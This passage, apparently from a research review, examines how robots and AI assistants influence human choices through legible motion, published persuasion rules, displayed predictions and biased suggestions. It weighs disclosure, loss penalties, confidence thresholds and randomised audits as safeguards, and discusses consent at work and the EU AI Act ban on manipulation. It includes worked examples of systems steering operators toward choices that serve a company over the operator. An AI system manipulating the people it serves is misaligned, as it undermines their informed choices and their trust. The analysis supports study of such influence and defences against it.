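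*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier research in which legible motion conveyed a robot's goal better than efficient motion and could also make people feel safer and more comfortable. However, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by jerking or suddenly replanning, and recommends that a robot give way or ask when movement can't resolve an ambiguity.

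Designers also have to decide what the movement should reveal. A robot in a hallway can show where it is going or which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) predicted that people would read the passing side faster and more accurately than the destination. Similarly, an operator reaching past the arm may care more about which way it will swing than about which tray it is heading for.

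Legible motion usually reveals the robot's own goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, used it to reveal the robot's guess about the user's goal while the user steered with a game controller. The software scored each possible movement as follows:

score = closeness to the inferred goal + λ × legibility

Legibility here compares how likely someone would be to make the movement if they wanted the inferred goal with how likely they would be to make it if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with that goal. When λ is 0, the robot gives ordinary efficient help.

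Twenty people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The researchers paused the trial halfway and asked which target the software had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with efficient help, 96% with λ at 5, and 99% with λ at 10. Some found the highest setting too assertive. In a second study, 15 people steered a real robot arm to one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced their controller input by 27% but lengthened the reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

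The robot's movement both reveals its guess about the user's goal and acts on that guess. When the software was confident and close to the target, the user's share of control could fall from 60% to 20%. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot were confidently wrong, this kind of help could make its mistake harder to ignore, but they did not test this directly. They also assigned the goals in the robot arm study, so it doesn't show how legible help affects someone who is undecided.

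Legible motion can serve a hidden aim. Bo and colleagues' delivery robot shaped its path to hint at a meeting place that suited the robot better. At the bench, if the robot reached for A very legibly, the operator would see sooner that A is coming but would learn nothing about the company's reward. The legible reach might also persuade more undecided operators, because they would have more time to notice the offer.

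A display can show the robot's guess about the user's goal before the robot acts on it. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a headset that shows the robot's possible paths and fades out those leading to goals the software rates as unlikely. The display changes as the user corrects the robot.

### Letting people state or correct an intention

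People can also make the robot's influence easier to see by telling the robot what they intend, because this records what they wanted before the robot acted. If the operator presses a button for B and then takes A from the arm, something has clearly changed.

Domínguez-Vidal, Rodríguez and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Perception–Intention–Action Cycle in Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested buttons of this kind on the bar-carrying robot. In one experiment, 27 volunteers came to a no-entry sign that the robot couldn't read. Without buttons, they had to push the robot back until it found another route. The buttons let them take the lead or reject the route instead. Their average force fell from 8.6 to 5.7 newtons with the buttons, and it was still lower than without them in the last quarter of the journey, after the robot had changed route. Everyone did the task without buttons first, so practice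 may explain part of the improvement.

In *Inference VS. Explicitness. Do We Really Need the Perfect Predictor?*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu compared inferring people's intentions with having people state them by pressing buttons. Eighteen volunteers carried the bar through a maze with at least eight routes. In one run, a neural network estimated the force they would exert over the next second, with about 92% accuracy, and the robot adjusted its route to match. In another, they pressed buttons for left, straight on or right. Everyone began with a baseline run without either method, then half used the predictor first and half used the buttons first. The 2024 paper, which apparently describes the same 18 people, adds a final run with both.

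| | Average force | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.8 N | 58 s |
| Predictor | 8.0 N | 61 s |
| Buttons | 5.2 N | 73 s |
| Both | 6.7 N | 67 s |

People pushed significantly less hard with the buttons than with the predictor, but the differences in time were not significant. They trusted the robot more with either system than with neither. They found the buttons safer and easier to use and the predictor more fluent. They split about evenly over which suited the task better. After trying the combination, more than three-quarters preferred it, but they always tried it last, when they had had the most practice. One volunteer liked that the robot could predict intentions but added that "it can be wrong".

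People used the buttons to tell the robot what they wanted, but the buttons did not show what the robot had inferred. A volunteer would discover a wrong guess only when the robot began to take the wrong route.

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), Huang, Mun and colleagues built a robot that shows one of its guesses about a person's intentions and lets the person confirm or correct it. In their task, a person lined up the two halves of each of four electrical connectors, in any order, and a robot arm pushed the halves together. If a push failed, the person could guide the arm by hand to try again. The software tracked intentions at several levels: which connector the person was working on, whether they wanted to work alongside the arm or guide it, and whether its guess that they wanted to guide it was correct.

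The tracker used Bayes' rule to update these estimates 30 times a second. Each update allowed for a 1% chance that the person's intention had changed, or about a one in four chance every second.

If the software's confidence that the person wanted to guide the arm stayed above 90% for half a second, the arm moved towards their wrist. The person could confirm the guess by taking hold of the arm, or correct it by moving their hand back to the parts, which sent the arm back to its own work.

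Ten people tried this system and a version without the correction step. In trials with at least one wrong guess, the correction step reduced the average energy people spent guiding the arm from 20.5 to 9.3 joules and the average time from 202 to 178 seconds, though both measures varied a lot. People rated the system 4.7 out of 5 for understanding how they wanted to interact, compared with 3.7 for the version without the correction step. Guiding the arm by hand throughout was much faster, at 64 seconds, but took far more effort.

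The drawback of disclosing a guess this way is that people find out about a mistake when a robot arm comes towards their hand. One participant described an unwanted approach as unsafe. The robot could have used a light on its arm to check its guess from a distance.

The tracker is also limited by Huang and colleagues' assumption that people choose their goals independently of what the robot does. If an operator switches from B to A because the arm is holding out A, the tracker can follow the switch but can't attribute it to the arm.

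### Persuasion under a public rule

An operator can know exactly how a robot decides what to recommend and still be influenced by it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what it will communicate, and a receiver who knows both the rule and what the sender wants. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case but must report the result honestly to a judge. The same example applies to a robot making recommendations to an operator at a workbench.

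Suppose order A is faster for 30% of products and order B for the rest. The arm can tell from the barcode which order is faster, but the operator can't. The operator wants the faster order and will follow a recommendation if at least 50% sure that it is right. The company wants as many products as possible started with A.

Without advice, the operator would always start with B. If the arm always recommended the faster order, the operator would start with A 30% of the time. If the arm recommended starting with A for every product, its advice would contain no information, and the operator would ignore it.

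The company instead publishes this rule: the arm recommends A whenever A is faster and in three-sevenths of the cases where B is faster, and otherwise recommends B. Out of 100 products, the arm correctly recommends A for 30. It also recommends A for 30 of the 70 products where B is faster. So when the arm recommends A:

probability that A is faster = 30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5

This is just enough for the operator to follow the advice. The operator therefore starts with A 60% of the time, and the recommendation is wrong in half of those cases, even though the rule is public and the operator reasons correctly.

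The advice doesn't help the operator. The arm's 40 recommendations of B are all correct, as are 30 of its 60 recommendations of A, so the operator uses the faster order for 70 products. Ignoring the arm and always starting with B would give the same result. Honest advice would give the faster order for all 100.

The only limit Bayes' rule places on the company is that the operator's belief that A is faster must still average 30% across the 100 products. Here it is 50% for 60 products and 0% for the other 40. The company's rule raises the belief to the operator's threshold as often as possible, and never above it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is common. When a receiver takes the action the sender wants least, the receiver is certain that the action is right. Otherwise, the receiver is usually on the verge of choosing differently.

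This works only if operators believe the company will keep to the arm's stated rule. Each time the arm scans a product for which B is faster, the company would gain by having it recommend A anyway. If operators suspected this, they would stop following the advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of what can make such a commitment believable, including legal duties to disclose evidence and public registration of medical trials. A factory could have an independent person check the arm's log. The public statement of the rule also has to be complete. "The robot recommends A whenever A is faster" is true and reassuring, but it leaves out the more important half of the rule, which is what the arm recommends when B is faster.

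The edging car designed by Peng and colleagues follows the same model, with the addition of the trust weight described earlier. The lowest trust weight at which any signal can work is:

minimum trust = (belief needed − original belief) / (1 − original belief)

This gives a threshold of 0.25 for the driver and (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.29, for the operator. An operator with a trust weight of 0.6 would follow a recommendation of A only if those recommendations were right at least 63% of the time. The arm could then wrongly recommend A for at most about 17 products in 100, instead of 30. A sceptical operator therefore gets more honest advice, provided the company knows how sceptical the operator is.

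Few drivers would read a published rule, so Peng and colleagues also calculate how far the car should edge forward. They choose the distance at which a driver relying on intuition would reach the same conclusion as one who knew the rule. In their simulation, this distance was 1.64 units, compared with 1.45 for the car that wrongly assumed full trust. They had to assume a formula for drivers' intuitions, and real drivers may read the movement differently.

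Peng and colleagues describe their approach as transparent. It is transparent about the rule, but by design the driver can't be sure whether a particular car is about to go. This uncertainty may be acceptable when the purpose is to make drivers more careful at intersections. It is much harder to defend at the bench, where the operator uses the slower order for 30 products in 100 so that the company can have more of them started with A.

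### When a prediction becomes a suggestion

Showing operators a prediction can also influence them. An operator who hasn't decided between A and B and sees "Predicted next part: A" may take A. The display then has the same effect as the arm's early movement, and the software records another correct prediction.

Some evidence from outside robotics supports this worry. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a task derived from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a person's winnings depend on a prediction about their choice. In one study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. Their later choices depended on how the AI made its predictions, and initially arbitrary predictions could become more accurate because people adapted to them. Unlike an operator picking up a part, people in this kind of task have a financial reason to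 care about the prediction. Still, the predictions influenced people who saw them only after choosing, so showing the operator a prediction afterwards might not be entirely safe either.

Knowing about the robot's aim may not help much. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, on an AI writing assistant that gave biased suggestions. The assistant shifted people's attitudes towards the position in its suggestions, and most did not notice. Warning them about the bias before or after they used the assistant did not reduce the effect. The effect was stronger than when people only read the suggestions as fixed text, perhaps because those using the assistant had worked the suggested views into their own writing. A warning might work better with a robot arm, because taking a part from it is a much smaller commitment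 than writing an argument, but that is not safe to assume.

Operators can't contest a prediction they don't know about, so disclosure is useful even if it doesn't weaken the robot's influence. Someone who had settled on part B and sees "Predicted next part: A" can press a button before the arm moves. Without the display, they would have to wait for the arm to move, then either reach around it or give in. Disclosure also leaves a record of disagreements, which would help anyone checking how often the software is wrong.

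The objection and the reply both seem right, but about different operators. Displaying a prediction mostly helps operators who have already chosen a part and mostly influences those who haven't. The display could therefore show a prediction only when the operator's movements strongly favour one part, and otherwise show the question "A or B?" This would sometimes fail, because the software can mistake an undecided operator for a decided one. The display should show the arm's next action even if this influences the operator's choice, because someone working beside the arm needs to know where it is going.

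The case for disclosing the robot's aim is stronger. Telling operators that the robot scores more when they start with A may tempt some of them to please the company, but if they aren't told, they have no reason to suspect that the arm's offer is anything other than a response to them.

### Testing whether disclosure works

A test should first measure whether people understand what the robot has disclosed. Researchers could pause the work, as Liu, Li and colleagues did, and ask what the robot predicts, what it will do next and which choice it is trying to bring about. Some of the robots in the test should not be trying to influence people's choices, because otherwise people who suspect every robot would get a perfect score.

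The test should also measure what people do. Suppose researchers randomly assign operators who usually start with B to one of four conditions. The arm either stays parked or fetches A, and a screen either stays blank or shows that the software predicts A and that the company prefers it. The shares who start with A might look like this:

| | Blank screen | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Arm parked | 10% | 20% |
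| Arm fetches A | 40% | 25% |

In this made-up example, the arm raises the share by 30 percentage points when the screen is blank and by only 5 when it is not. But the screen itself adds 10 points, so disclosure reduces the total influence from 30 points to 15, rather than to 5, measured against a parked arm and a blank screen. Researchers would miss this if they did not also test the parked arm under both screen conditions.

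Researchers should deliberately include wrong predictions and record how many operators correct them, how quickly, and with how much effort. They should also check whether people make better choices, by their own standards, than they would if they ignored the robot. The operator in the case with the company's published rule could answer every question about that rule correctly and still gain nothing from the advice.

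Trust ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. Drivers in the BAIT study trusted the transparent car most, but that car also let them go first. An operator might similarly trust a robot arm more because it has a friendly screen, without learning what the arm is steering them to do.

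## Limiting influence in the robot's planning

Disclosing a robot's influence leaves operators to deal with it themselves. Designers can also limit the influence by changing the score the robot maximises, the actions it may take, how confident it must be before acting early, or how it responds when an operator resists.

### Penalties and hard limits

In the leader-follower game, order A gives the arm 10 points and the operator 6, while order B gives them 7 and 8. Committing to A therefore costs the operator 2 points. A penalty makes the arm's planner count that loss:

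penalised score = robot's score − weight × operator's loss

If the penalty has weight w, order A scores 10 − 2w and order B still scores 7, so the arm commits to A only when w is below 1.5. At a weight of 1, A scores 8, so the arm still commits to A and the operator loses 2 points, even though the penalty is working as written.

A hard limit rules out any plan that lowers the operator's score by more than a set amount, however much the robot would gain. If the limit is 1 point, the arm can't commit to A and selects B. A penalty with a weight of 2 would no longer protect the operator if the company raised the arm's score for A from 10 to 20, because A would then score 20 − 4 = 16, which is more than B's 7. But a hard limit doesn't penalize losses below it, so the arm could lower the operator's score by 0.9 points to gain 0.1, and do so on every product.

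Both methods fail if the software estimates the operator's scores incorrectly. Suppose it doesn't account for the awkward reaches in order A and puts the operator's score at 7.5, which makes the calculated loss 0.5. With a weight of 2, A scores 9, so the weighted method selects A. The hard limit allows it too, but the operator still loses 2 points. The software can also overestimate the loss. If the operator would really score 8 under either order and the software still calculates a loss of 2, both methods select B and the arm gives up 3 points without benefiting the operator. Designers could have the software use the largest plausible loss, which would protect operators better but make overestimates more common.

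*Courteous Autonomous Cars* applies a penalty of this kind to driving. The car adds its own costs to a weighted courtesy term, which is the increase in the human driver's cost over a baseline. The term does not reward the car for leaving the driver better off than the baseline, partly because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. In simulation, a car with a higher courtesy weight left a larger gap when it merged, and when the human was driving a little faster, it merged behind them instead. The courtesy term also helped to reproduce the paths of real drivers in recorded traffic, which suggests that people drive with some courtesy. However, nobody in the study drove alongside the courteous car, and the method assumes that the car knows the driver's costs.

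### Loss compared with what?

The 2-point loss in the game is the difference between the operator's score under order A and the score when the arm commits to B. Suppose instead that the baseline is a parked arm, and that the operator then has to fetch every part and scores only 5. Order A is now a gain of 1 point, so neither the penalty nor the hard limit applies. If the baseline is whatever the arm did last month, and it used order A then, the loss is zero.

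*Courteous Autonomous Cars* compares three baselines: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right while the car approached from the left. The car slowed down for the driver when the baseline was an absent or helpful car. When the baseline was a car that kept its speed, the car went first because the driver would have had to wait anyway. The third baseline therefore does not penalize a robot for staying in someone's way if it is already there.

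Choosing a baseline is harder still when people's preferences change, because many changes are for the better, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out. An operator might discover after a month that A is easier to fit first. An arm that treated any departure from the first week's preference as harm would then work against the operator. Designers would need to know how the preference would have developed without the arm, which nobody can observe.

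### When a robot can change what people prefer

Research on penalising changes in preferences began with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained software on past choices to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. As a stand-in for having no recommender, they used one that showed items at random. They then trained recommenders to maximise:

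score = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under random-recommender preferences

An item that appeals only to preferences the system has created scores high on the first term and low on the others. With simulated users, a recommender trained only on the first term over the long run scored 7.49 on it but −0.08 and −1.09 on the other two. Training on all three gave 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so the penalty reduced engagement, the first term, by about 30%.

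The rise in the other two figures is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained the system to raise them. More encouragingly, the method still worked when the software had to learn from users' choices alone how their preferences change. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would be beneficial, and real users' preferences may change in more complicated ways.

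*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) considers whose preferences a system should serve if it can change them. Standard planning models use a fixed reward function, but in this paper's model it can change at every step, partly because of what the system does. The paper compares eight possible objectives for such a system.

A bench example shows how these differ. Suppose an operator would always start with B if left alone. While they prefer B, starting with A is worth −1 to them compared with starting with B. If the arm gets them to start with A ten times in a row, they come to prefer A, and each later start with A is worth +1. The arm plans for 100 products.

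| Preferences that count | Does the arm push A? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Yes: −10 + 90 = 80 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | Yes: 100 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those held at the start | No: −100 | Can work against later changes of mind |
| Those the operator would have had without the arm | No: −100 | Gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences |
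| Those held at each moment, provided the arm doesn't alter them | No | May leave the arm little to do |
| Those held now, looking one product ahead | No: −1 | Some influence pays off immediately |
| One set chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which preferences are right |
| Every set the operator might come to have | No: −100 under the preference for B | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable plan |

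The objective in the last row allows a plan only if, under every possible set of preferences, it is at least as good as doing nothing. The arm could still fetch B for an operator who was about to take it, since that saves time under either preference.

How far ahead the robot plans also affects whether it influences the operator. If it serves the preferences held at each moment, pushing A becomes worthwhile only after more than 20 products, so an arm that planned ten products ahead would not try to influence the operator. But a short horizon can also encourage influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets attention now but loses trust later, a loss that a system planning only one step ahead does not take into account.

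"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives an AI could be given and concludes that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Even an AI that serves someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant that serves this ambition turns him into someone who hates being one.

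These are theoretical examples in which the preferences are known. No robot experiment seems to have penalised a shift in a person's preferences or used one of the more cautious objectives. Sagheb and colleagues cite the 2024 model as a way to represent a partner whose strategy changes, but they designed their own planner to maintain influence.

### Why a safe robot can still steer people

Designers can also limit the robot to actions that don't affect people, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe as a way to remove a system's incentive to influence them. At the bench, the arm could bring both parts and hold them equally close to the operator. Another option is to hide the incentive by having the robot plan with a model in which its actions have no effect on people. An arm that treats the operator's choice as fixed can't plan to change it, although its movements may still change it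 by accident.

Most restrictions on robots are meant to prevent injuries, and a robot can obey them and still influence people freely. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents a planner called SLIDE, designed to be "maximally influential, but only when a safety backup control exists". It looks for movements that let the robot reach an object without a collision, even if the person takes the worst action within a predicted range. The range depends on how SLIDE predicts the person will respond to the robot's plan. If it predicts that the person will move out of the way, the range is narrower and the robot can act more assertively.

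The researchers tested SLIDE in 1,000 simulated trials with two arms, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person tried to take a different kind of object than the robot did. In one trial, the robot went for a bottle that the person had been reaching for, and the person switched to a mug.

| Planner | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for anything the person could do | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
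| SLIDE | 1.9% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was almost as safe as the more cautious planner, and it was faster because it influenced the person. The safety rule would allow this influence even if the person had really wanted the bottle. The BAIT car also rejected plans that its software rated too risky, but within those limits it tried to make drivers yield. A rule about collisions is not enough to limit influence, because such a limit has to refer to the person's choice or to what the person loses.

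### Confidence before acting early

A robot that helps based on predictions can wait to act until it is confident enough. Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, proposed choosing early actions by weighing confidence against risk. Suppose fetching the right part early saves 3 seconds and fetching the wrong one loses 9. With confidence p, the expected saving is 3p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. This calculation counts only time. If the designers also count the chance that a wrong fetch changes the operator's mind as another 18 seconds lost, the threshold rises to 27/30, or 0.9.

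A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence is accurate. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) studied software for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremors or poor coordination. Using recordings of 32 people in kitchens, the software predicted actions such as cutting and pouring half a second before they began. It was right 40% of the time, but its confidence was off by about 40 percentage points on average, mostly because it was far too high. Adjusting the confidence to match the accuracy on separate recordings reduced this error to about 4 points.

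If the device's confidence is accurate, the threshold is roughly the minimum share of its actions that should be right. With a threshold of 0.8 and a confidence error of 0.04, at least 76% of its actions should be right, provided the error is that small among high-confidence predictions. It may not be, because 0.04 is an average over all predictions. Raising the threshold also makes the device help less often. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) therefore measures both the share of cases in which a robot would act and its accuracy in those cases.

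No robot acted in the kitchen recordings, so the choices used to adjust the confidence were not influenced by one. Engineers who used an assembly arm's own log would not have this advantage, because the arm's influence can distort its recorded accuracy.

Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested confidence thresholds with people. Participants ordered fruit for a smoothie from a menu of 12, and a robot arm predicted each choice from their gaze. It planned a movement once its confidence reached 0.36 and started moving at 0.43, going further the more confident it was. It grasped a fruit only after the person asked for it aloud, and it stopped and replanned if its prediction was wrong. The arm responded about 2.5 seconds faster on average than one that waited for the request.

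Withholding the grasp made the robot's mistakes easier to undo, but people could still see where its arm was going. Huang and Mutlu counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's eventual request, so they would also have counted it as correct if the arm's movement had led the person to change their request to match.

A robot's low confidence about a person's intention can mean that its sensors are poor or that the person hasn't decided. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for future assistants, recommends choosing whether to act, suggest, ask, wait or stay silent based on the source of the uncertainty. A robot arm that can't see the operator's hand might wait for a better view. If the operator is undecided, more watching might not help, and the arm could ask or leave the operator to decide.

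A threshold can also give a robot a reason to influence people. The cooking robot designed by Ghose and colleagues steers people towards actions that reveal their goal, and a robot that must be 90% confident before helping has more reason to do this. A threshold also doesn't stop an arm that is 80% sure the operator wants part B from fetching part A to change their mind. To prevent this, the rule must also limit early action to the part the arm predicts the operator wants.

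### Giving way to an operator who resists

Huang and Mutlu's robot arm yielded to the person as soon as they asked for a different fruit. SLIDE yielded more slowly. In one simulation, it tried to make a stubborn partner switch objects before choosing another object for itself. SLIDE had collisions in 1.8% of trials with stubborn partners, but in 3.8% of trials with partners who always went for the object it seemed to be heading for.

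Some robots respond to resistance with more influence. Mun and colleagues' switching controller switched to pure influence when too few of its recent merges had succeeded, so drivers who refused to yield could expect a less predictable car. An assembly arm could instead stop pushing a choice for the rest of the shift after a worker refuses it once.

Having the robot yield when people resist protects only those who do resist. An undecided or trusting operator may never refuse, and even people with a stated preference often go along with the robot. Most did in the mutual-adaptation experiment, where the robot was meant to yield to stubborn users.

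The bottle experiment and the smoothie study tested limits with people, but neither shows how much influence the limit prevented, because the smoothie study measured speed and the bottle experiment compared its robot with one that never pushed. Researchers have tested the courtesy penalty and the preference penalty only in simulation or on recorded data. A hard limit on an operator's loss is still a proposal.

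### A randomised audit

Carroll, Chan and colleagues recommend auditing because researchers lack reliable tools for measuring manipulation. An audit at the bench could use the earlier method for checking the arm's accuracy, which keeps the arm parked for randomly chosen products. The software would record which part the arm was due to fetch, and the auditor would compare how often operators took that part with and without early help. Tray positions and any gradual change in preferences would affect both groups about equally.

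Suppose operators take the recorded part 50% of the time when the arm stays parked, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size, the usual approximation is:

products per group = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The 7.84 comes from the chosen risks of error. The audit would need about 770 products in all, and detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,560 products per group. By the same calculation, the sweets experiment, with 33 people per condition, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 33 percentage points.

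A company that didn't want to slow down half its products could withhold help from one in ten. It would then need about 217 products without help and 1,950 with it.

These figures assume that the operator's choice on each product is independent, but habits carry over. An operator who has got used to starting with A may do so even when the arm is parked. The two groups would then look alike even though the arm had changed the operator's choices in both. Randomising whole shifts would reduce this problem but require more products. If a shift covers 50 products and choices within a shift have a correlation of 0.05, the auditor needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many products, or about 27 shifts per group. To detect habits that last for months, the auditor would have to randomly assign new operators to work with or without early help.

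The audit measures choices, so it would miss an operator who reconsidered but kept the original part. The auditor could also record how long operators hesitate, which Pandya and colleagues used in their diamond game as a proxy for the mental effort of choosing. Recording the operator's hand movements before the arm moved would again help separate people who follow the arm from people who avoid it.

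Finding no difference also would not prove that the arm had no influence, because with 384 products in each group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

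## Consent at work, law and standards

At a factory bench, the employer decides what the robot arm is rewarded for and keeps its log. An operator who dislikes being steered by it can complain, put up with it or look for another job. An employer might argue that the operator agreed to this by taking the job.

### Whether taking the job is consent

The employer's argument starts from the widely accepted view that employees let the company organise their work within reasonable limits. The assembly sequence falls within those limits, since a supervisor could tell everyone to start with A. A robot arm that only leads operators towards A leaves them freer than an instruction would, because they can still pick up B. If they have consented to instructions, the argument goes, they have also consented to this milder method.

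The last step of the argument is doubtful. Operators who receive an order know what the company wants and whom to complain to. They can say that A strains the wrist, and if someone gets hurt, there is a record of the order. Steering can produce the same result without an order for operators to object to.

People can't consent to something they don't know about. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) apply the legal idea of informed consent to social robots. They argue that people have to understand the information they receive, and that a label or a contract clause isn't enough to achieve this. Even understanding may not be enough. In one experiment they describe, researchers told participants that they could stop a series of menial tasks at any time. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half did.

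Berzuk and colleagues write mainly about robots with faces and voices, from the perspective of Canadian law, and their case study is a robot for a child with autism. An assembly arm has no facial expressions, but their example of a robot that can hand someone an object and be unable to take it back applies well to assembly work. An operator who has accepted A from such an arm has to find somewhere to put it before reaching for B.

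The employer could answer much of this objection simply by telling operators that the arm scores more when they start with A. Missing information is therefore a strong objection only when the company hasn't explained the steering.

Unequal power is harder to fix. Berzuk and colleagues discuss "take it or leave it" contracts, which one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse, and note that courts seldom interfere with them. Many employment contracts work this way. Few would say that people who accept night shifts on these terms haven't consented to them. But an applicant can weigh a night shift against the wage, and the law still limits working hours because people who need a job may accept terms that harm them. Unequal power is a reason for limits that an agreement can't remove, even though it doesn't cancel every agreement. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of bars, which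 profit from selling alcohol and therefore owe customers a duty of care, even though the customers chose to drink. A company that profits from an arm's influence could similarly have a duty to check what the arm does to people, whatever they signed.

The arm can also change after the operator has agreed to work with it. Suppose it used to fetch whichever part the operator was reaching for, but an update now gives it a point for every product started with A. Companies routinely replace machines without renegotiating contracts, and asking for new consent after every update would be impractical. But an arm with a new reward function looks the same as before, so operators can't see the change as they would a new machine. A reasonable compromise would be to tell operators whenever the arm's aim changes, or when an audit finds that an update has shifted their choices by more than an agreed amount.

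### Operators' intentions as data

A robot arm that steers people needs data about what they intend to do. In *Industry 5 and the Human in Human-Centric Manufacturing*, Briken, Moore and colleagues (2023) reviewed 34 papers on people and technology in warehouses, then closely analysed the 11 that gave people the largest role. They criticise engineers because even these papers tended to reduce workers to suppliers of data about intentions and movements, which the technology needed to run smoothly. None gave workers a voice in decisions. The papers associated ideas such as fallibility and obstruction with workers far more often than with machines, and one simulation represented the worker with a smiling emoji.

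These eleven papers come from one online repository, so they can't represent the whole field, and papers about models don't show how factories treat their staff. But other evidence also suggests that researchers rarely study the people who will use these robots. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies with 1,031 participants. The studies identified only 61 participants as workers, and all but two of the studies took place in laboratories.

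The most revealing data at the bench may be the records of an operator's hand starting towards B and then turning to A. The company could use these records to improve the arm's predictions, to learn which movements make people switch, or to identify and discipline the operators who hesitate most. An operator who accepts the first use might well object to the other two.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits such reuse. A company has to specify why it collects personal data and can't freely use the data for an incompatible purpose. If it collected the data to help the arm fetch parts, it would struggle to justify using it to rank operators by their hesitations. Using the data to learn how to steer operators is a less clear case, because the company could describe this as improving the arm's assistance. Consent is also doubtful under the GDPR where one party has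 much more power, so employers usually need another legal basis to process employees' data. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI practices. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the original bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and that each case needs its own assessment. *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. It adds that consent can't make a banned practice lawful, so a clause in an employment contract wouldn't protect the employer.

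The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system meets all of several conditions. Suppose order A is 3 seconds faster than order B but requires two extra awkward reaches. The operator makes 400 products per shift and may choose either order. The arm's planner has learned that starting early towards A makes people more likely to choose A, and nobody has told the operator that the arm is rewarded for this.

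| Condition | Does the arm meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes. The planner learns how people respond and acts on its predictions |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable. The operator sees the movement but not its purpose |
| The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable. The operator may know that A is tiring but not that the arm is promoting it |
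| The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Probably, on some products |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others | Doubtful |

The Act doesn't define the techniques in the second row. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft for this omission and for other vague terms. They favoured defining subliminal techniques broadly, to include any that leave people unaware of how the influence works. The arm would meet that definition, but not a narrower one that requires a stimulus people can't perceive. They also proposed that a decision should count as informed only if the person understands the AI's influence on them, and this operator doesn't understand it.

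Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, the company can't escape it just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" complicates this for manipulative techniques. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines on the bans that a system can learn manipulative techniques nobody designed into it, which is close to what happened with this planner. But the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that these guidelines are non-binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the law means.

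The main difficulty in applying the ban is showing significant harm. Suppose an audit finds that the arm's early movement raises the share of products started with A from 50% to 60%. The operator then starts 40 more products per shift with A, which adds 80 awkward reaches to the 400 they would have made anyway. Their wrist may be sorer, but it would be hard to call one such shift significant harm. The loss of a free choice isn't enough either, since the ban requires the distorted decision to lead to further harm.

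Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, harm may accumulate over time. How severe, lasting and reversible the harm is also matters under the guidelines, as does the person's vulnerability. Eighty extra reaches per shift come to about 17,600 over 220 shifts, which could matter to someone with a wrist injury. For a healthy operator, the company could reply that the arm increased the total number of awkward reaches by only a fifth. Short experiments wouldn't settle this. In their review, Bassi and colleagues found that a collaborative robot's speed affects people's stress and mental workload, but they didn't measure injuries after a year of being steered by one.

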